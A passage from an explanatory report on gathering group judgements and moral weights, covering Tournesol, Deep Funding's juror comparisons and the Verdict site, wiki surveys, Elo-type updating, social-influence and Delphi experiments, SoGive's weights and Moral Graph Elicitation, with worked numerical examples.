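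Hoang and colleagues tested the whole process on 30 simulated users. The honest users mostly agreed with each other, while the dishonest ones wanted the exact opposite and vouched for one another. With a low limit, the final scores correlated positively with the truth even when most users were dishonest. A higher limit was more accurate when most users were honest. The results got worse when users preferred to compare good videos, especially if the limit was so strict that the process hardly rescaled anyone.

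The simulation assumed that every verified user was honest, so it tested the defence against fake accounts but not against real people who coordinate to manipulate the results. Both tests measured success by correlation with the truth, so they didn't check the scale's zero or unit.

With real data, there are no known true values to check the results against. The process has run on Tournesol since September 2023, and several active users reported that it interpreted their answers better than before, but nobody collected feedback systematically. Hoang and colleagues suspect large biases among the contributors and offer no security guarantee for the process as a whole. They suggest predicting how people who don't take part would have voted and giving more weight to contributors from underrepresented groups. They point out that the extra weight would reward anyone who lies about belonging to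 such a group. Post-stratification in an ordinary survey has the same weakness in principle, but few people have a reason to exploit it there.

### Deep Funding: expert jurors and real money

Deep Funding divides money among the software projects that Ethereum, a network for digital currency and contracts, depends on. Jurors who know the field see two projects, choose the more valuable one, and say how many times more valuable it is. They can't cover thousands of projects, so other people build AI models that propose weights for all of them. The jurors' answers determine which proposals were most accurate.

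Between December 2024 and March 2025, 51 jurors cast 611 votes. When two jurors compared the same pair of supporting software libraries, they picked the same one 89% of the time. For Ethereum's main projects, which are more alike in importance, they agreed only 63% of the time. That figure is based on 60 pairs, and its 95% interval of about 51% to 75% starts just above the 50% expected by chance. Jurors who took longer over a main project did not give noticeably larger or smaller ratios.

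The jurors agreed even less on how many times more valuable one project was than another. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez examined 407 of the comparisons, made by 37 jurors. None of the jurors ranked projects in a circle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), but few had much chance to, because they made a median of 12 comparisons each, spread over 47 projects. Some of their ratios did contradict each other, as did those of the researchers Sempere studied.

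Gasquez then removed one juror at a time and recalculated the weights. Removing one juror, who had made 17 of the 407 comparisons, changed the projects' scores by 34% on average. Removing the next most influential juror changed them by about 5%. One person who gives large numbers could therefore redirect a good deal of money. A limit like Tournesol's would have curbed this juror's influence, but with so few answers per project, it would also have pulled most projects towards the same score.

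Allan Niemerg, who took over the collection of jurors' answers, reports an even clearer case in *Lessons from Building Verdict* (2026). One juror called the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing it. After the answers were reconciled, Solidity received about a quarter of all the funding. The juror may not have wanted that, and the website gave no warning of it.

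Jurors in the trial typically gave a ratio of 5, but the weights that best fitted all their answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. Niemerg concludes that jurors exaggerated differences about threefold. That may be partly true, but disagreement between jurors could produce the same gap on its own. Suppose 70% of jurors call A five times as valuable as B, and 30% call B five times as valuable as A. Two random jurors then disagree about the order 42% of the time, close to the 40% in the trial. The geometric mean of their answers is a ratio of 1.9, even if no juror exaggerated.

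For the next round, Niemerg built a new website, Verdict, which opened in December 2025. Jurors now choose the three projects they consider most valuable and compare them with seven others, so the projects that will get the most money also get the most answers. Jurors can skip pairs, and they see an AI-written summary of each project, which many of them liked, and an AI model's suggested winner and ratio.

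The suggestions probably make the answers more consistent, but they make agreement harder to interpret. Niemerg based them on an existing ranking of the projects and told the model to depart from it less than 10% of the time. The summaries were matched to each project's place in the same ranking. If jurors now agree more often, it may be because they have all seen the same hint. The jurors' answers are supposed to test the AI models' weights, which is difficult if an AI model's weights helped shape the answers. It would be safer to show the suggestion only after a juror has answered, and to record both the original answer and any change.

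For the supporting libraries, a project's maintainers no longer compare pairs. They see a list of AI-generated weights and correct the ones they disagree with, perhaps four to seven out of 70. This saves a lot of work, but most of the final weights come from the model.

Verdict also opened jury service to anyone with a registered Ethereum name. About 50 people logged in during the first three months, and about 20 finished. Most of the useful answers came from people the organisers had approached personally. Niemerg therefore suggests requiring every project to provide a juror before it receives money. That would bring in knowledgeable people, who would all have a stake in the result.

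*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* describes how the new round will divide $350,000 among 98 projects. To screen out bad answers, a committee of three reads the judgements and accepts only those with a strong written rationale. The committee can catch a thoughtless 999, but its members may find arguments stronger when they agree with them, and they have far more influence than any juror.

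Traders then bet on what the accepted judgements will imply, and the market prices set the payments. A project that bets on itself to raise its price should lose money to traders who expect the jurors to value it lower. This discourages market manipulation, but everyone with a bet has a reason to influence the jurors.

The organisers also considered asking jurors only which project is more valuable. They kept the ratios because they feared that otherwise the money would be spread too evenly and a team could gain by splitting its work into several projects. The ratios are noisy, but the fear is reasonable, because without ratios the differences in funding would depend on how often jurors agree.

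### Lists that anyone can extend

In all of these projects, someone has to decide which items people compare. Matthew Salganik and Karen Levy proposed leaving this partly to the participants, in a format they called a wiki survey. Participants vote on pairs of ideas for as long as they like and can add their own ideas for others to vote on. The New York City mayor's office used a wiki survey to collect ideas for a greener city, starting with 25 ideas, and participants added hundreds more. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from participants.

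That is a strong argument for open lists, because the people who design a survey of moral outcomes may not have thought of how fish die, or of what it is like to care for a disabled relative without help.

Letting participants add items also changes what the scores mean. In a wiki survey, an item's score is the estimated chance that a randomly chosen participant would pick it over a randomly chosen other item. Suppose three harms have Bradley–Terry strengths of 4, 2 and 1. Their chances of being judged worse than a random other harm on the list are 73%, 50% and 27%. If participants then add three trivial harms, each with a strength of 0.1, the original three scores rise to 88%, 77% and 65%, although nobody has changed their mind. The worst harm initially scores almost three times as much as the mildest of the original three, but only about a third more after the additions.

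Reporting the Bradley–Terry strengths instead avoids this only if people share the same values. If they don't, adding items, such as near-duplicates, can change the order of the existing ones. On an open list, participants can do this deliberately, for example by adding twenty versions of a harm that usually loses to the one they care about.

Another disadvantage of late additions is that earlier participants never saw them. If a newspaper article about fish farming leads someone to add an item on fish, and the article's readers then visit the site, the people who judge fish will differ from those who judged everything else. Showing every participant a few of the same items would reveal this, since the scores of those items would shift when the crowd changed. A project could also collect suggestions first, merge the duplicates, and close the list before anyone votes, but it would then miss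 whatever people think of later.

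## Revising weights through repeated feedback

A project can also show people the results so far and ask them to answer again. The Effective Altruism Forum proposal for moral weights in AI systems depends on this step. Contributors would start from provisional weights and adjust them over many rounds, so the weights could improve as people learn more. But people may also move towards each other's answers simply because they have seen them.

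### A proposal for adjustable weights

Under the proposal, the starting weights come from a profile of a being's capacities and of the desires that can be frustrated. The profile has five levels:

1. **Homeostasis:** nutrition, water and respiration.
2. **Physical comfort:** rest, sleep and avoiding pain.
3. **Basic agency:** moving about, choosing a posture and using tools.
4. **Social and cognitive life:** social interaction, exploration and learning.
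5. **Complex agency:** caring for young, shaping the environment, creativity and self-expression.

Someone checks which abilities from the five levels a cow, a crow or a chatbot plausibly has, then works out its weight under several ethical views. One view bases the weight on the ability to suffer, which is at the second level. Another gives more weight to higher social and cognitive abilities, and a third gives equal weight to every being above a basic threshold. This produces a range of starting weights, which could be very wide. A chatbot that can learn and create but feels no pain might get a weight near zero on the first view and outrank a cow on the second. The proposal offers the five levels only as an illustration and gives no formula for turning a profile of abilities into a number.

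Contributors then see sample weights, such as 0.3 for a cow and 0.25 for a crow. They adjust these to fit their own beliefs and say how confident they are. For each being, the project records an ideal weight, based on what people think they ought to value, and a real weight, based on what their choices reflect.

Separate binary comparisons, fitted with a Bradley–Terry model, would measure how good or bad an experience is. One example compares a week of isolation for a parrot with a week in a tight cage for a chicken. If respondents already consider how much parrots matter when they answer, multiplying the result by the parrot's moral weight will count that weight twice.

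The proposal doesn't specify a rule for how people's adjustments should change the weights. That rule would affect the results as much as the choice of starting weights.

### What an updating rule decides

Suppose three people give a cow weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0. The arithmetic mean is 0.47 and the geometric mean is 0.31, so using the arithmetic mean makes the cow's weight about 50% higher.

Stated confidence can matter even more. If the person who said 1.0 is very sure and counts three times as much as each of the others, the geometric mean rises to 0.50. If the person who said 0.1 gets the triple weight instead, it falls to 0.20. This rule makes sense if confident people tend to be right, but it also gives extra weight to anyone who always claims to be certain.

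Contributors could instead compare two animals at a time, with an Elo-type rule updating the weights after each answer:

change in the log of the cow's weight = K × (result − prediction)

The result is 1 if the respondent says the cow matters more and 0 if they choose the crow. The prediction is the cow's share of the two weights, here 0.3/(0.3 + 0.25), or about 0.55. The crow's log weight changes by the same amount as the cow's, in the opposite direction. The project chooses the constant K, which sets how quickly old answers lose influence.

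| K | Cow's weight after one vote for the crow | Later votes needed to halve an old vote's influence | Typical random swing in the cow-to-crow ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.298 | 138 | a factor of 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.284 | 14 | a factor of 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.228 | 2 | a factor of 2.1 |

(The last two columns are approximations for a pair on which respondents split about evenly.)

With K at 0.5, one vote is enough to put the crow above the cow. Lowering K to 0.01 steadies the weights, but they would then take hundreds of votes to reflect a real change in people's views. Like a Bradley–Terry fit, an Elo-type rule turns near-unanimous votes into a large ratio between weights, even if everyone thinks the difference is small.

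### Agreement without learning

Suppose the website shows the three people their geometric mean, 0.31, and each of them moves halfway towards it on a logarithmic scale. The person who said 0.1 now says 0.18, and the person who said 1.0 says 0.56. The highest answer was ten times the lowest and is now about three times as high. After two more rounds, it is only 1.3 times as high, which looks like a consensus even though nobody has learned anything about cows.

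The statistic the website displays also affects the weight people settle on. If it shows the arithmetic mean in each round and people again move halfway toward it, they converge on 0.41 instead of 0.31.

The same habit makes starting weights hard to get rid of. Suppose a project starts a cow at 0.3, counts that as one answer, and displays the geometric mean of all the answers so far. Every contributor privately thinks the weight should be 0.03. If they answer independently, the displayed weight falls to 0.031 after 100 people. If each instead answers halfway between the displayed weight and their own view, it is still 0.039. The starting weight's influence falls to 1% after 99 independent answers, but only after about 12,700 halfway answers.

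A project should ask each person for their own weights before showing them any numbers. The proposal instead has contributors start by reviewing the sample weights.

### Experiments on social influence

The halfway rule is only an assumption, but experiments confirm that people move towards the answers they see. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. They worked in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or nothing. They earned money for being close to the truth, but not for agreeing with each other.

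Students who saw other people's answers converged strongly, but the group's estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The truth often ended up near the edge of the group's range or outside it. These students still became more confident than students who hadn't seen any answers. Since feedback can raise confidence without significantly improving accuracy, a project that shows people each other's answers would have little reason to give confident people more influence.

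Two details of the experiment matter for anyone building such a website. The geometric mean of the first answers was closer to the truth than an individual's answer 77% of the time, compared with 21% for the arithmetic mean, because a few people guessed far too high. Lorenz and colleagues also removed four answers they called "fun moves", in which students entered an absurdly large number, for example to see how far the displayed average would jump. If students do this when paid for accuracy, visitors to an open website will too. A limit on each person's influence, like Tournesol's, would help.

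*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports a more favourable result from a larger experiment, in a study written with Devon Brackbill. The 1,360 participants estimated things like the number of sweets in a jar. Those in the main condition belonged to networks of 40 people who all had the same number of connections. They gave an estimate, saw the average of their direct contacts' estimates, and revised twice.

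The spread of answers fell by 43%, but this time the groups improved. The average error fell by 23% for individuals, 12% for the group median and 10% for the group mean. People who revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's improved by only 3%, and their groups did not improve significantly.

Becker explains this with a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which each person's new estimate is a weighted average of their old one and their contacts' estimates. Suppose the true value is 100. Ana guesses 90 and gives her own guess a weight of 80%, while Ben guesses 50 and gives his own only 20%. After one round, both say 82. Their average has risen from 70 to 82 because the more accurate person was less willing to move. In Becker's data, too, people with larger errors made larger revisions.

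Becker also argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size. A reanalysis by another researcher found that its individual participants had become more accurate. That can happen even if the group's average doesn't improve. Suppose the truth is 10 and two people guess 9 and 13. If both move halfway to their average of 11, they will say 10 and 12. Their average error falls from 2 to 1, but their average guess is still 11.

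In other networks, one person had far more connections than anyone else, and the group followed that person. The error of the group mean fell by 43% when the central person's estimate pulled the group towards the truth, but the group became less accurate when it pulled the other way. A starting weight that every contributor sees could have much the same effect.

In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people, including these two. They found that unequal influence tends to help when a few of the first answers are extremely high, and to hurt when the answers spread evenly around the middle. A few extremely high answers can dominate a plain average, and giving one person extra influence reduces their effect because that person probably didn't give one of them. Answers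 about animals also have a long tail, but a project can handle that with a geometric mean or a median, without giving anyone extra influence.

All of these experiments used questions with a right answer. The benefit that Becker found depends on accurate people changing their answers less, and nobody has shown that people who refuse to change a moral weight are more likely to be right; they may just be stubborn. Suppose one member of a ten-person panel insists on 1.0 for a cow, while the other nine start at 0.1 and move halfway to the displayed geometric mean each round. After ten rounds, the nine will say 0.25, and if they continue long enough they will approach 1.0.

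People conform on moral questions, even online. In *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity* (Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory), participants rated decisions in dilemmas like the trolley problem (whether to sacrifice one person to save several) before and after seeing other people's ratings. They tended to move towards the group. Those with utilitarian leanings, who judge mainly by consequences, moved more often and further than those who judge mainly by duties and rules. If the same holds for moral weights, repeated rounds of feedback will favour the views of people who think no amount of money is worth a life, because they are the least likely to move.

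The effect may be weaker for moral questions than for others. *Moral conformity in a digital world* cites a study in which people conformed less when judging violations of moral norms than violations of social norms or decency. But people's answers about how many cows equal one person seem easier to sway than their judgments about whether something is wrong, since few people have a number in mind.

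### SoGive's Delphi process

The Delphi method is an established way to collect revised judgements. Panellists answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and often the reasons for them, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or forceful person to dominate. SoGive, a British organisation that rates charities and advises donors, used a Delphi process to set its moral weights.

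SoGive (2021) interviewed major donors and ran pilot surveys, then surveyed a nationally representative sample of 500 people in the UK and received 13 responses from members of the effective altruism movement. Its own analysts wrote down their weights and reasons without consulting the survey or each other. They revised their weights after seeing the survey results, the notes from the donor interviews, and their colleagues' anonymous weights and reasons. SoGive then took the median.

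The analysts valued saving a life as much as 110 years of doubled consumption for one person, 30 years without severe depression, or 750 years of averted suffering for a chicken in very poor conditions. SoGive then set its standard for an excellent charity at £5,000 per life saved, converted the other weights into pounds, and rounded them.

| Outcome | Median per life saved | Exact price | Published price | Amount per life at the published price |
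|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year of doubled consumption | 110 | £45 | £50 | 100 |
| One year of severe depression averted | 30 | £167 | £200 | 25 |
| One year of a chicken's suffering averted | 750 | £6.67 | £5 | 1,000 |

SoGive rounded its prices to avoid a false impression of precision, which is sensible for each price alone but changes the trade-offs between them. A year of depression is as bad as 25 years of a chicken's suffering according to the medians, but 40 years according to the published prices. This 60% difference comes from rounding alone. SoGive's *Guided moral weights clarification tools* uses the ratios between the published prices as its standard weights. SoGive also offers donors trial versions of tools for working out their own weights.

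The survey answers needed a lot of interpretation. *SoGive's moral weights*, a post written before the main survey, reports that people in the pilots tended to enter 0 when their reasoning showed they meant infinity. Suppose five people are asked how many years of doubled consumption equal a life, and they answer 10, 50, 100, infinity and infinity. The median is 100, but it falls to 10 if the last two people enter 0 instead.

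People in the pilots also responded too little to changes in the numbers involved. SoGive changed the survey to deal with both problems, but later said that several respondents' answers still failed its consistency checks. It suggested that less direct questions might work better.

The 500 members of the public influenced the final weights only as far as their answers persuaded SoGive's analysts, who knew which answers came from the surveys. This protects against careless answers, but it means the weights represent the views of SoGive's team rather than those of the British public.

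SoGive reports the final medians but not the analysts' first answers, so readers can't tell how much the feedback changed the analysts' minds. Before the process, SoGive used placeholder weights heavily influenced by GiveWell's. The final figure of 110 doublings for a life is close to the 100 GiveWell adopted in 2019. The analysts may have found GiveWell's reasoning convincing, or they may have started from its number and not moved far. Publishing the weights from both rounds would help distinguish these explanations.

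### Dropout between rounds

Agreement can also increase because people who disagree leave. Most of the evidence on this comes from medicine, where researchers use Delphi panels to decide questions such as which outcomes clinical trials should measure. *The COMET Handbook* describes a panel on surgery for oesophageal cancer that lost 15% of its professionals and 17% of its patients between the first two rounds.

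*Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* warns that people with minority opinions may be more likely to drop out, which would exaggerate the consensus. This is plausible, but *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* found that researchers usually don't examine why people leave. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* adds that studies seldom report how the panel changed, although the final consensus comes only from those who finish.

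A modest difference in dropout can have a large effect. Suppose 70 of 100 people think that a cow matters more than a crow, and 30 disagree. In each round, 5% of the majority and 30% of the minority leave. The first round loses 12 or 13 people, fewer than the cancer panel lost. After three rounds, about 60 of the majority and 10 of the minority remain. Agreement has risen from 70% to 85% and the Bradley–Terry gap has doubled, although nobody has changed their mind.

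Analysts can check whether dropout may be biasing the weights by comparing the first answers of participants who stayed with those of participants who left. If the two groups differ, analysts can keep the leavers' last answers in the calculation. This is harder on an open website, where people come and go instead of answering in set rounds.

### Asking which value is wiser

Instead of asking people to adjust a number, researchers can ask them whether a change of view is an improvement. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, works in four steps:

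1. **Interview.** Participants choose a difficult message to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Another chatbot, based on GPT-4, asks them what they would pay attention to in replying.
2. **Write a card.** The chatbot turns the answers into a short description of a value, which the participant can edit.
3. **Compare.** GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another. Participants read three of these and say whether the person in each story became wiser. They can also answer "not sure".
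4. **Build a graph.** If a majority agrees that the person became wiser, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one.

Participants judge which value is wiser rather than which one they like best. One value is wiser than another in a given situation if people who have learned to choose by it no longer need the other, because the wiser value clarifies what really mattered or balances it with something else.

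The process produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which scores a value higher when the values it improves on also score highly. Suppose people judge A wiser than both B and C, and D wiser than A. A has two arrows pointing to it and D has only one, but D ranks higher because its arrow comes from A, which has a high score itself. With the usual settings, D scores 3.3 times as much as B, and A 2.7 times.

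Ranking values by PageRank lets a less common view reach the top if people recognise it as an improvement. The value "Informed Autonomy" was the most common among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. As the researchers added more participants' answers, it rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a ranking by direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find relevant experience without choosing experts in advance. The result is encouraging, but it concerns only one value on one topic.

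Participants mostly liked the process. About 89% thought their own value ended up in a fair place in the graph, and 70% said they learned something about other people's values. These results are evidence that participants would accept the outcome, but they aren't evidence that the highest-ranked values are wiser.

The main weakness is that GPT-4 writes the stories, which are meant to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A skilled writer could probably make the reverse change look plausible too. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results and that they don't know how easily a convincing story sways people. A good test would be to show some participants a story that moves from value A to value B, and others an equally persuasive one that moves from B to A.

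The number of judgements is also small, since 500 people with three stories each could give at most 1,500, or about 15 per arrow. A narrow majority among 15 people could easily be chance, though the researchers report that participants mostly agreed on the direction. The researchers found only one small cycle, which they left out when they combined the results.

PageRank scores rank ways of responding to a situation, and a value's score rises if someone adds inferior values beneath it, so the scores aren't moral weights. But the question could help people revise moral weights. Suppose a contributor lowers the weight of a cow from 0.3 to 0.03 after reading about cows' brains. Other people could see the reason and judge whether it justifies the change, without first seeing how many people agree.

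### Ideals, behaviour and drift

The Forum proposal's separate records raise the question of which weights to use. A person may sincerely believe that farmed animals deserve protection and still buy cheap chicken. The proposal describes this as a gap between ideal and real weights, and its author hopes repeated feedback will narrow it.

Neither weight is easy to observe. The author distinguishes what people believe from what they say, since they may want to look good. Contributors can enter only what they say. Purchases are ambiguous too. Suppose eggs from caged hens cost £1 less per dozen, and a hen lays 25 dozen a year. Someone who buys them is declining to pay £25 to keep a hen out of a cage for a year. But a person who held SoGive's weights might do the same, because SoGive expects an excellent charity to spare a chicken a year of suffering for £5. The purchase may also reflect habit,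 a tight budget or ignorance of how the hens live.

Narrowing the gap between people's ideals and their behaviour isn't necessarily progress, because people can do it by lowering their ideals to match what they buy. A project would have to decide which of the two should move towards the other. For a funder who wants to know what people think is right on reflection, behaviour is useful mainly as a reason to ask further questions.

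It is also hard to tell whether people are learning or just drifting. *How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making* reports an experiment in which 68 people made moral decisions before and after watching another person's decisions. That person was either helpful or antisocial, and participants' preferences came to resemble those of the person they had watched. If people move towards good and bad examples alike, a change in their preferences doesn't show that they have learned anything.

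Even where there is a right answer, feedback can mislead. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* tested a version of the Delphi method and found that people influenced each other substantially even on questions they could have solved by logic. Groups often went wrong when a question suggested a compelling but false answer. People who first admitted they weren't sure learned more than those who were confidently wrong, which is another reason not to give confident answers extra influence.

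A project can measure how much of the change in people's answers comes from the displayed number by first collecting a private answer, then showing different numbers to randomly chosen groups. The numbers could be real averages from different sets of earlier contributors, so that nobody is misled. Another group would see no number, because some people change their answers even without feedback, as they did in the kidney experiments.

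Suppose one group sees a weight of 0.1 for a cow and later gives a geometric mean of 0.17, while another sees 0.9 and gives 0.52. The displayed numbers differ by a factor of nine and the answers by a factor of three, so on a log scale people have moved about halfway to the number they saw. The analyst can then infer an original weight of 0.3 for both groups. If people also read each other's reasons, the same comparison would show whether the reasons changed their answers beyond the effect of the number, but not whether the reasons were good.
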